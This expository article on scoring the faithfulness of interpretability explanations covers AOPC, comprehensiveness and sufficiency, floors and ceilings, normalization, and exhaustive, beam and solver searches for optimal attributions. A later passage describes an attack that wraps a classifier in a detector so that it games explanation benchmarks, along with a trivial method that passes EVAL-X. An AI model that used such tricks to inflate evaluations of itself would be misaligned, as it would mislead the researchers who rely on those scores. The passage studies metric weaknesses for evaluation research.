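# Upper bounds and reference optima for scoring interpretability explanations

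## What a faithfulness score measures and why it has no fixed scale

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained machine-learning model gets from an input to an output. A neural network computes its output from a very large number of learned values, and nobody can read the reasons for an answer directly from those values. Researchers therefore use methods that produce simpler explanations, such as a list of the words that mattered or a diagram of a few components. These explanations can be wrong. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model computes. Whether people find it convincing is a separate property, usually called plausibility. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues point out in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explained text classification, that a model may give reasons that people agree with but that it did not use. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding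 of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that unfaithful explanations can give users unjustified confidence and hide a model's failures.

A faithfulness metric measures how well an explanation matches the model. The score also depends on the model, the input and the metric, so it means little unless we know what an uninformative explanation and the best possible explanation would score in the same setting.

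### The explanations that get scored

An attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a diagnostic model that predicts meningitis. An attribution method might rank "fever" and "stiff neck" highest, which might lead a physician who had settled on influenza to reconsider.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, includes a much-studied test case in which Mary and John go to the store, John gives an apple to someone, and the model must supply the name "Mary". A circuit for this task would be a small set of components, and the connections between them, that together pick out the right name.

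Other explanations concern activations, the intermediate values a network computes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction can then be described in words. In an example from *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a direction that is active on the words Tokyo, NYC and Paris is described as "city names". A readable dictionary may not be faithful. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) separately assess the evidence for readability, faithfulness and practical use.

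A probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts some quantity, such as the state of an Othello board, from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, researchers often conclude that the model represents the board. But the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats probes and saliency maps (attributions drawn over an image) as useful clues that need a causal test before they count as an explanation of the mechanism.

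The usual causal test is ablation, which means removing an input feature or model component, or replacing its value, and seeing how the output changes. One can delete or mask a word in a text, or use activation patching on a component. Li and colleagues, for example, start from the prompt "Paris is the capital of", swap in an activation recorded while the model read the same prompt about Rome, and compare the answers. Mueller and colleagues report one argument for patching, which is that the component only takes values it would really have, whereas zeros or noise may not be such values. Deleting words has a similar drawback, because the shortened sentence may resemble nothing in the training data, and this may cause part of the change in output.

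### Scoring an attribution by removal

The standard metrics for attributions repeat the ablation step by step. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, overwrote small squares of an image with random pixels, the most relevant square first, and averaged the fall in the classifier's score. They named the result the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. For a model *f*, an input *x* with *N* features and a removal order *r*, Edin and colleagues write it in this form:

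$$\mathrm{AOPC}(f,x,r)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[f(x)-f(x \text{ without } r_1,\dots,r_i)\bigr]$$

Comprehensiveness is the AOPC when the features with the highest attributions are removed first. If the attribution is good, the output falls early, so a higher score is better. Sufficiency is the AOPC when the features with the lowest attributions are removed first. The output should then stay high for as long as possible, so a lower score is better.

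One of Edin and colleagues' toy models has four yes-or-no inputs with weights 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Suppose the inputs stand for the words of a review, "The plot dazzles throughout", and the output is how positive the review is. The whole sentence scores 1.0. Because the model only adds, each weight is the exact contribution of its word, so removing words in order of their true attribution starts with "dazzles".

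| Words removed | Output | Fall from 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| dazzles | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| dazzles, throughout | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| dazzles, throughout, plot | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| all four | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The falls average 0.90, which is the comprehensiveness. In the opposite order they are 0.0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, so the sufficiency is 0.35. The scores also depend a little on the scoring convention. Samek and colleagues include the starting point, where the fall is zero, which would make the comprehensiveness 0.72. DeYoung and colleagues instead remove words in bins, the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, to make long and short documents easier to compare.

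### Is 0.25 high?

A correct attribution need not score 0.90 on comprehensiveness. Edin and colleagues' other additive model has weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and its true attribution scores 0.75 on comprehensiveness and 0.50 on sufficiency. Both scores are worse than those for the review only because this model spreads its weight over more words. A faulty attribution for the review that ranks "throughout" ahead of "dazzles" would score 0.775 on comprehensiveness, which is better than the other model's true attribution.

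Interactions between words shift the scale further. If a model adds 0.7 when either of the first two words is present and 0.3 when either of the last two is, every removal order scores between 0.325 and 0.60. If the model instead requires both words in each pair, the range becomes 0.65 to 0.925, so the worst attribution for the second model scores higher than the best attribution for the first. This is why Edin and colleagues ask whether an AOPC of 0.25 is high. It is high if the model's upper limit is 0.3 but not if the limit is 0.8, and they found trained classifiers with average limits close to each of these values.

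Published results show the problem. DeYoung and colleagues measured sufficiency, for which lower is better. Importance scores assigned at random got 0.330 on movie reviews, while the best method they tried on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, got 0.389 on that dataset. Compared directly, the random scores look better, but random scores got 0.487 on e-SNLI, so the method beat them on the same data. DeYoung and colleagues reported the random results as "a point of reference" because the metrics depend on the underlying model.

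Some of this dependence is arithmetic. If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.6, removing parts of the input cannot lower that probability by more than 0.6. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) presents an attack that exploits this dependence. It manipulates the model's confidence to inflate comprehensiveness and sufficiency without changing the predictions or the explanations.

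A faithfulness score also depends on the data. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define "sufficiency" differently, as the probability that other inputs to which an explanation applies get the same label. If "contains a zebra" explains why a model labelled one photograph as savannah, other photographs with zebras should get that label too. Their measure varies with the inputs the model receives, so if an explanation of an animal recogniser leaves out marsupials, it may score well in North America and badly in Australia.

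### Floor, ceiling and normalized score

The remedy is to report where a score lies between two reference points. The lower one, the floor, is the score obtained without the information the explanation is supposed to supply. There are several kinds of floor, so a normalized score is ambiguous unless you know which one was used. A random floor is the average score of explanations drawn at random. A worst-possible floor is the lowest score any explanation can get. For probes, *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) uses a simple-input floor, which is how well a declared set of simple inputs predicts the quantity being probed.

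The ceiling is the highest score that any explanation of the permitted form can reach on a given model, task and metric. The distance between ceiling and floor is the headroom, and

$$\text{normalized score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

A result of 0 means the explanation scores no better than the floor, and 1 means it scores as well as possible. If the floor were zero, an AOPC of 0.25 would become 0.83 with a limit of 0.3 and 0.31 with a limit of 0.8. The formula also works for sufficiency, where the lowest score is best, because the numerator and denominator change sign together. It fails when the limit equals the floor, and when the two are very close, a slight error in either one changes the result a lot.

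The normalized score depends on the choice of floor. The faulty attribution of the film review scored 0.775, with a ceiling of 0.90. Its normalized score is 0.77 if the floor is the score of the worst possible removal order, 0.35, but only 0.55 if the floor is the average score of a random order, 0.625.

A reference optimum is a concrete explanation whose score is used as the ceiling or as an estimate of it. An oracle is a reference explanation built with information the evaluated method does not have, such as labels or the true mechanism. An oracle does not always reach the ceiling, because an explanation can be the best in another sense without having the highest score.

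### Three things "best" can mean

A reference optimum can mean the explanation that maximizes the metric, the best explanation of a permitted form or size, or the mechanism the model uses. In the film review example, one attribution is all three because the model is very simple.

Even there, an attribution can get the maximum score and still be wrong, because AOPC depends only on how the attribution ranks the words. An attribution that gave "dazzles" 0.28, "throughout" 0.26, "plot" 0.24 and "the" 0.22 would also score 0.90, although it is badly wrong about how much each word contributes.

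The permitted form of explanation can also be too narrow to describe the mechanism. In the model where either of two words is enough, removing one changes nothing and removing both lowers the output by 0.7. The true explanation is a rule, which a list with one number per word cannot express. Edin and colleagues suspect that sensitivity-n, another faithfulness metric, fails on such models because each of the two words would need an attribution of zero, yet the two attributions would have to add up to the whole effect. A size limit causes a similar problem, since even the best circuit of ten components is a poor account of a mechanism that uses forty.

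Li and colleagues scored descriptions in words by having a second language model use each description to predict how active the direction would be on each word. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, multiplied by 100. The existing labels, which served as the gold standard, scored 43.3, while descriptions from a model trained to imitate such labels scored 45.6. The gold labels are therefore not the metric's maximum, but the result leaves open whether the new descriptions are more accurate or only suit the predicting model better. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in scores of this type to choices in the scoring pipeline, which is a reason to interpret them with care.

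Researchers get their reference points in four ways.

- **Search** tries many candidate explanations and keeps the one with the highest score, as Edin and colleagues do when they test every removal order of a short text.
- **Proof** derives a limit that no explanation can pass, such as Garg's result that no probe can beat the best prediction from the model's full input.
- **Construction** builds or trains a model around a chosen mechanism, as Mueller and colleagues did with a known circuit for the Mary-and-John task.
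- **Supervision** fits the reference with the help of labels, and in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark a supervised method was the best at locating concepts in activations.

These references can give different values. An incomplete search may underestimate the maximum score but cannot overestimate it, while a proved upper bound may be higher than any real explanation can score. Construction gives the true mechanism, but that mechanism may score below the maximum.

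### A ceiling belongs to one metric

All this assumes a settled metric, but there are many. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows how far they can diverge by comparing three attributions for one model and one input. The input has four features and a score of 20. Two of the criteria are single-step versions of the removal metrics. Comprehensiveness is the fall in score after deleting the two top-ranked features, and sufficiency is the fall after keeping only those two. The third, infidelity, is the mean squared difference between each feature's attribution and the fall when that feature alone is removed.

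| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on exactly one criterion. The best possible infidelity is zero, since a squared error cannot be negative, and the attribution that reaches it ranks last on the other two criteria. The model is an ordinary one, in that adding a feature never lowers its score. A reference optimum for infidelity would be a poor standard for judging comprehensiveness here.

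Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight criteria in a common notation and conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified relation. It requires an explanation to be accurate about the model, but a list of important features can mean either that the prediction depends on those features, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they are enough to support the prediction, which sufficiency tests.

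*DeepFaith* (2025) shows that an attribution is optimal on ten faithfulness metrics at once if its sums over any set of removed features track the effect of removing them, but not every model has such an attribution. The additive film model does, namely its weights. The model in the table does not. Removing its features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, so the attributions of the first two would have to add up to more than those of the last two. But removing the first two together lowers the output by 14, which is less than the 19 from removing the last two together.

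Shanklin and colleagues argue that when no attribution is best on every criterion, the choice should depend on how the explanation will be used. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting the factors with the largest Shapley contributions, a method that divides joint effects among the factors involved. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to the model's risk score, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. That notice is optimal as a division of responsibility, but it gives the applicant no reason to check the credit-use entry, even though correcting a mistake there would lower the score by 4.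 Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone can also fail, because if two faults are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, both get a score of zero.

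## Searching for the best possible attribution score

To compute comprehensiveness or sufficiency, one needs only the model, the input and an attribution. Anyone who can score one attribution this way can score thousands and keep the best. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, call this property solvability. For a metric *m* on which higher is better and an input *x*, an explanation *e\** solves the metric if

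$$m(x,e^*)\ \ge\ m(x,e)\quad\text{for every attribution } e$$

The score of *e\** is then the ceiling for that input, and *e\** itself is a reference optimum.

Most attribution methods start from an idea of what importance means, and their inventors test them on a metric afterwards. Zhou and Shah compare five of these methods. The gradient method measures how strongly the output reacts to tiny changes in a word's numerical representation, and integrated gradients adds up such reactions along a path from a blank input to the real one. Occlusion deletes one word at a time and records the fall in output. LIME deletes many random combinations of words and fits a linear regression to the results, and SHAP estimates Shapley values. Zhou and Shah ask why, if the metric measures quality, we shouldn't instead search for the explanation with the highest score.

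Two metrics need no search, because Zhou and Shah prove that occlusion is optimal for both. Occlusion scores each word by how much the output falls when that word alone is deleted. The first metric is whether deleting the top-ranked word changes the predicted class. Occlusion's top-ranked word is the one whose deletion lowers the output most, so if any single deletion can flip a two-class prediction, deleting that word does. (This may not hold with more classes, because a smaller fall can flip the prediction if all the lost probability goes to one rival class.) The second metric is the rank correlation between the attribution scores and these same falls, so occlusion's correlation is 1.0.

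This optimality may only mean that the metrics are too simple, since deleting one word at a time misses words that can substitute for each other, such as "great" and "superb". Comprehensiveness and sufficiency avoid this problem by also removing words together, but they have no ready formula for the optimum.

### Exact search

Two properties make the search manageable. A metric is value-agnostic if, like AOPC, it depends only on how the attribution ranks the words. There are infinitely many attributions for a text of *N* words but only *N*! orderings, so trying every ordering is certain to find the optimum. A metric is additive if it is a sum of terms

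$$m(x,e)=\sum_{l=0}^{N}h\bigl(x,e^{(l)}\bigr)$$

in which $e^{(l)}$ contains only the *l* highest-ranked words and their attributions. A half-finished ranking then already has a partial score. Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the difference between them have both properties.

Trying all orderings soon becomes hopeless, since 12 words have 479,001,600 of them. A much cheaper exact method exists. It is a fresh derivation from the AOPC formula, not a result from Zhou and Shah's paper. After *i* removals, the output depends on which words are gone but not on the order in which they went. If two orderings have removed the same words so far, the one with the lower running total can never overtake the other, so we can drop it. Let *d*(*S*) be the fall in output after removing the set *S*, and *V*(*S*) the highest running total over all ways of removing *S* word by word. Then

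$$V(\varnothing)=0,\qquad V(S)=d(S)+\max_{j\in S}V(S\setminus\{j\}),\qquad \text{ceiling}=\frac{V(\text{all words})}{N}$$

Suppose a model adds 0.3 if a review contains "fun" and 0.7 if it contains "great", "superb", or both. For a review with all three words, the calculation goes from small sets of words to large ones.

| Words removed | Fall in output | Highest running total |
|---|---|---|
| fun | 0.3 | 0.3 |
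| great | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| superb | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| fun, great | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| fun, superb | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| great, superb | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| all three | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The best possible score is 1.7 / 3, or about 0.57. The best order removes "great" and "superb" first, even though the first deletion changes nothing.

This dynamic programming technique needs one model output for each of the 2<sup>*N*</sup> subsets, which is 4,096 for 12 words. Taking the minimum instead of the maximum gives the lowest AOPC, which is the worst possible comprehensiveness and the best possible sufficiency. To optimize comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, one replaces *d*(*S*) with the output for the words in *S* alone minus the output for all the other words.

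Zhou and Shah call exhaustive search impossible for their test sentences, which average 19 words. A 19-word sentence has about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> orderings of its words, too many to try, but only 524,288 subsets, few enough to check them all. At 30 words there are more than one billion subsets, so longer texts still need a heuristic.

### Beam search

Zhou and Shah use beam search, which builds the ranking from the top down and keeps only a fixed number *B* of candidates at each stage.

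1. Try each word as the most important one and compute the partial score.
2. Keep the *B* candidates with the best partial scores.
3. Extend each of them with every word it has not yet ranked, and again keep the best *B*.
4. Repeat until every word has a rank, then return the candidate with the best total.

The last step shifts all the values by the same amount so that, as far as possible, words that count against the prediction get negative values. This doesn't change the ranking, so the score stays the same.

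The search examines at most *B* × *N*(*N* + 1)/2 extensions, or 19,000 for 19 words and a beam of 100. With a beam of 1, it takes the word that scores best at each step. On the toy review, it removes "fun" first and ends at 0.53. A beam of 2 also keeps "great" as a candidate for the first removal and finds the true maximum of 0.57.

Zhou and Shah used a RoBERTa language model trained on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They used beam search with a beam width of 100 to maximize comprehensiveness minus sufficiency.

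| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

If we take 0.740 as the ceiling and the random score of 0.218 as the floor, normalized comprehensiveness is 0.89 for LIME, 0.75 for SHAP and only 0.56 for occlusion, even though occlusion is the proven optimum for two other metrics.

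The search is also practical to run. Sufficiency was 0.020 at every beam size, and the other scores changed as follows. Times are for a single graphics card.

| Beam size | Comprehensiveness | Difference | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.717 | 0.697 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.731 | 0.711 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.734 | 0.714 | 1.15 |
| 20 | 0.736 | 0.716 | 1.72 |
| 50 | 0.739 | 0.719 | 2.85 |
| 100 | 0.740 | 0.720 | 4.37 |
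| LIME, for comparison | 0.682 | 0.649 | 4.75 |

Even the narrowest beam search scored better than LIME and took less than a tenth of the time. Zhou and Shah conclude that anyone who accepts these two metrics as measures of quality has no reason not to use the search as the explanation method.

### The effect of an underestimated ceiling

The true ceiling for comprehensiveness may be higher than 0.740, because the beam discards candidates and the search maximized the difference between two metrics rather than comprehensiveness alone. The scores level off as the beam widens, but this is only weak evidence that they are near the maximum. All the candidates in a wide beam can still share the same early mistake, especially when the best first deletion has no visible effect on its own.

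An underestimated ceiling makes normalized scores too high because it shrinks the denominator without changing the numerator. If the true ceiling on SST-2 were 0.78, LIME's normalized score would be 0.83 instead of 0.89. In the toy review, an attribution that ranks "fun" first would get a perfect normalized score with a beam width of 1. With the true ceiling and the worst-possible floor of 0.43, it scores 0.75.

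A worst-possible floor found by heuristic search has the opposite problem. The search may miss the lowest score, and a floor that is too high makes normalized scores too low. The two errors can partly cancel, but they may not. They matter most when comparing models, since the same search may come closer to the limits on one model than on another. Edin and colleagues, who normalize scores to compare models, see the amount of computation required as a reason to look for faster metrics.

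In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared several heuristics with exhaustive search. They looked for the best set of words to keep or remove at each of four sizes, from 5% to 50% of the text, and allowed most methods about 1,000 runs of the model. Their own method, parallel local search, starts ten searches from random sets of the required size. Each search repeatedly swaps words in and out, and accepts a new set only if it improves the score.

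On the 500 shortest SST-2 test sentences, exhaustive search reached a comprehensiveness of 56.29 on a scale of 100. Parallel local search reached 56.28, plain random search 56.11 and LIME 52.42. The near match between random and exhaustive search is weak evidence that random search would do as well on longer sentences, because a ten-word sentence has only 252 subsets of five words and 1,000 random tries cover nearly all of them.

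The heuristics' results diverge on longer texts. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages of around 120 words, random search reached 55.78 and parallel local search 72.78, while LIME scored 52.02. With a floor of zero, LIME's normalized score would be 0.93 if random search supplied the ceiling, but 0.71 if parallel local search did. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with documents of about 300 words, random search reached 32.47 and LIME 33.86, so LIME's normalized score would be above 1 with random search as the ceiling. A score above 1 shows that the search missed the best possible score, but a search can also miss it when LIME's score stays below 1, as random search did on BoolQ. Parallel local search was still improving on FEVER when it ran out of budget.

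Hase and colleagues' searches can choose an unrelated set of words at each size, while a ranking has to add words to the set it already has. Their ceiling may therefore be too high for any single ranking to reach, and part of LIME's shortfall may come from this restriction.

### Does the optimum exploit the metric?

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. An attribution found by search might score well only because of a quirk in the formula, or because the search found odd word combinations that happen to disrupt the model's predictions. Zhou and Shah tested both possibilities.

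They first scored the beam-search explanations on four metrics that the search had not optimized. Deleting beam search's top-ranked word flipped the prediction for 25.0% of sentences, close to occlusion's optimal 26.4% and far above 3.4% for random rankings. When words were deleted in ranked order, beam search flipped the prediction after 25.2% of the words on average, the lowest share of any method. On the rank correlation that occlusion maximizes, beam search scored 0.438, behind LIME at 0.527.

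Random rankings scored best on the fourth metric, which adds words back from least to most important and checks whether the model's confidence rises steadily. Words that count against the prediction rank lowest, so a good ranking adds them first and confidence dips before it rises. Random rankings produce a steadier rise. Zhou and Shah reasonably conclude that the metric is flawed. However, all four metrics rest on the same idea as the two that the search optimized, so agreement among them is only weak evidence of faithfulness.

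Next, they added random noise to the ranks. If the high score depended on a few exact combinations of words, a slight reshuffling should lower it sharply. Comprehensiveness fell a little faster for beam search than for the other methods, but beam search still had the best score at the highest noise level, when many words had changed places. They also compared attributions with human ratings of how positive or negative each word is, and beam search had the second-highest agreement, after LIME. This comparison assumes that the model relies on emotionally charged words, which is likely but not certain for a sentiment classifier.

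The most informative check used planted signals. Zhou and Shah gave reviews random labels and altered the text to match, so a model could predict the label only from the alteration. They inserted a word such as "terrible" or a sentence such as "I like this movie", or replaced common words, for instance using "a" for one label and "the" for the other. They altered both classes in some versions and only the positive class in others. The table gives precision, the share of the planted words that a method ranks at the top.

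| Planted signal | Beam search | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word, both classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Inserted word, one class | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Inserted sentence, both classes | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Inserted sentence, one class | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Replaced words, both classes | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Replaced words, one class | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.28 |

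The optimum best reflects the planted mechanism when deletion matches that mechanism. If only positive reviews contain an inserted sentence, deleting it produces an ordinary review, which the model has learned to classify as negative, but if both classes contain one, deleting it produces a text that belongs to neither. The same problem arises when the mechanism replaces words, because deleting "the" does not turn it into "a". The attribution with the highest comprehensiveness can therefore be a worse guide to the mechanism than one with a lower score.

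A method cannot find the highest score on this last test by searching, because the score depends on information about the mechanism that the method does not have. For ordinary metrics, Zhou and Shah point out that any method can be made "optimal" by defining the metric as closeness to that method's output. Optimality therefore matters only if there is an independent reason to trust the metric. They would prefer to test whether explanations help people with a practical task.

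Hase and colleagues discuss an example that De Cao and colleagues had raised against search. A model counts digits to decide whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A search for a small set of digits that preserves the answer "more 8s" can return a single 8, although the model counted every digit. Hase and colleagues reply that the search met its objective, which was to preserve the prediction, and that anyone who wants to know which digits the model used has to define what "used" means and search for that.

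### Inputs the model never saw in training

Hase and colleagues accept that, for a fixed model, the missing words caused the fall in confidence, even when the shortened text is unfamiliar. They object to unfamiliar texts because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. If a model never saw a masked word in training, its reaction to one depends largely on its design and random starting values.

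Hase and colleagues' remedy is to add to each training batch a copy of every text with 50% to 95% of the words hidden at random, keeping the original label. Accuracy on normal texts fell by only 0.7 points on average, but the best comprehensiveness found by parallel local search fell from 72.78 to 47.80 on BoolQ and from 37.72 to 24.07 on FEVER. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, it fell only from 87.95 to 86.18. The researchers argue that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find deletions that push the model's confidence to an extreme.

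Unfamiliarity is probably part of the reason, but the new training also teaches a model to keep its answer when words are missing, which should lower comprehensiveness even if unfamiliarity plays no role. The 72.78 remains a valid estimate of what an explanation can score on the original model, but it is less clear how much of that score reflects what the model does with complete passages.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* describes an extreme way to exploit this weakness. The attack adds a detector that identifies whether a text is a complete review, an explanation on its own, or a review with the explanation removed. Complete reviews go to the original model. The system reports full confidence in the predicted label for an explanation alone and zero confidence for a review with the explanation removed. On movie reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based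 explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing classification accuracy. The score for random explanations rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME scored on the original model.

The attack shows that two systems can agree on every real review and still have very different ceilings. Because it changes the model, it does not show that a search on an ordinary model returns false explanations. Normalizing by the ceiling would not reveal the attack, because when the detector never errs, comprehensiveness equals its upper limit, the model's confidence in its original answer.

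Training the evaluator on incomplete texts does not rule out gaming. EVAL-X, a metric from 2021, gives the explanation to a separate model trained on randomly masked texts and checks whether that model can recover the label. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* reports a simple method that satisfies this metric using nothing about the classifier except its predicted label. The method returns the words in the review most typical of that label. The evaluator was right 83.7% of the time with ten words and 92.4% with 100 words, compared with 92.5% for the original classifier on full reviews.

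### When a method beats the optimum

An optimum holds only for the explanations that the search was allowed to consider. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) demonstrate this with linear explanations, which approximate a model near one input by a weighted sum of features. An explanation may use at most *k* features, and its weighted sum must exactly equal the model's output at that input, which they call anchoring. Among these explanations, they look for the lowest fidelity error, a scaled average of the squared difference between the weighted sum and the model's output on nearby inputs.

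Koriche and colleagues solve this as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers; here, those variables determine which features to use. Given enough time, the solver finds the best solution for the sampled inputs and proves that no better one exists. They tested the method on small neural networks for 16 datasets, with ten inputs per dataset, five features per explanation and 5,000 sampled neighbours.

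LIME got a lower error than the solver on several datasets, for example 0.094 against 0.104 on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. The solver's error is the proven minimum for permitted explanations, so LIME's explanations must have been outside the permitted set. They respected the limit of five features but broke the anchoring condition in all 160 tasks. In 7 of the 80 classification tasks, LIME's weighted sum missed the model's output by more than 1, which is half the distance between the two class labels, −1 and +1. LIME's advantage over the solver tended to be larger when it was further from satisfying the condition, with a correlation of 0.92. Even without meeting the condition, LIME had a higher error than the solver in 56 tasks.

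The order reversed on a second measure, relevance error, which is how far the model's outputs differ from its original output on inputs with the same weighted sum as the original. LIME did worse than the solver on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other. On a credit-approval dataset, LIME's relevance error was 0.043 and the solver's was 0.007.

How to interpret LIME's higher score therefore depends on whether explanations must be anchored. If they must, LIME's explanations do not qualify. Otherwise, the solver's result was not the upper bound, and finding that bound would require solving the problem again without the anchoring condition.

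Within 120 seconds, the solver proved optimality for every input with up to 69 features, but for only 2 of the 60 inputs with 149 features or more. For the rest, it returned the best solution it had found, which bounds the optimum from only one side, as a beam search result does. Koriche and colleagues got the other bound by solving an easier problem that caps the total size of the weights instead of the number of features. Every explanation permitted in the original problem is also permitted in the easier one, so the easier problem's minimum cannot be higher. On Musk, a chemistry dataset with 644 features, the average minimum error is between 0.077 and 0.124. This range is wide, but it limits how much the best solutions found could still be improved, which a single heuristic score does not.

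## Normalizing attribution scores by their attainable range

A search that finds the highest AOPC for an input can also find the lowest by keeping the worst candidates instead of the best. Edin and colleagues use these two limits to normalize each score, placing it between the scores of the worst and best possible removal orders. They call the result Normalized AOPC (NAOPC), and it is mainly meant for comparing models.

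### Four small models worked by hand

Edin and colleagues use the four toy models introduced earlier to show where the limits come from. Each model takes four yes-or-no inputs and outputs 1.0 when all four are present. Removing an input sets it to zero.

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_1 &= 0.2x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3+0.4x_4\\
f_2 &= 0.0x_1+0.1x_2+0.7x_3+0.2x_4\\
f_3 &= 0.7(x_1\lor x_2)+0.3(x_3\lor x_4)\\
f_4 &= 0.7(x_1\land x_2)+0.3(x_3\land x_4)
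\end{aligned}
$$

The symbol ∨ means "or", so the first bracket in $f_3$ equals 1 if either input is present. The symbol ∧ means "and", so the same bracket in $f_4$ equals 1 only if both are present. The film-review model is $f_2$. Four inputs can be removed in 24 orders, few enough to try them all. For each model, the table gives one of the best orders and one of the worst, with the fall in output after each removal.

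| Model | Best order | Falls | AOPC | Worst order | Falls | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 4, 2, 1, 3 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 | 3, 1, 2, 4 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.50 |
| $f_2$ | 3, 4, 2, 1 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.35 |
| $f_3$ (OR) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.0, 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.60 | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.325 |
| $f_4$ (AND) | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 0.7, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.925 | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 0.3, 0.3, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.65 |

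The OR model scores low because the first removal never changes the output, while the AND model scores high because removing one input of a pair cancels the pair's whole contribution.

The weights of an additive model are its true attribution, and they reach both limits in the table. They still score worse on $f_1$ than on $f_2$ because $f_1$ relies on more inputs. Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few inputs may be a good property in a model, but they would measure it separately, with entropy, which is 1.85 bits for the weights of $f_1$ and 1.16 bits for those of $f_2$.

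The normalized score defined earlier, NAOPC, is computed in the paper's algorithm as (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit). The formula in the paper's text subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would give scores between −1 and 0. This is an error, because the published scores lie almost entirely between 0 and 1. Edin and colleagues also apply the algorithm's formula to sufficiency, so their best normalized sufficiency is 0. After normalization, the true attribution gets a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0 on both additive models.

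Edin and colleagues suspect that metrics based on how many words one must remove to change the prediction also favour models that rely on few words. The toy models support this. If the prediction changes when the output drops below 0.5, someone following the true attribution has to remove two of the four inputs of $f_1$ but only one of the four inputs of $f_2$.

### Results on trained classifiers

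To test this on real models, Edin and colleagues used twelve public language models with 66 to 124 million parameters, based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2. The developers had trained each model on reviews (SST-2, Yelp or IMDB), on SNLI, or on AG-News, a set of news items sorted by topic. Edin and colleagues tested each of the six review classifiers on all three review datasets.

The study compares eight attribution methods. Three use gradients, and three (LIME, SHAP and occlusion) hide words. The other two are specific to this type of network. One uses the attention weights of the last layer, and the other, DecompX, follows each word's contribution through every layer. The researchers removed words by replacing them with a mask token.

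The exhaustive search covered 339 Yelp reviews and 66 SST-2 sentences of at most 12 words. The average upper limits of about 0.3 and 0.8 mentioned earlier both come from the Yelp reviews. The lower limit is for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB, and the higher one is for a BERT model trained on Yelp. The limits also varied between inputs to the same model.

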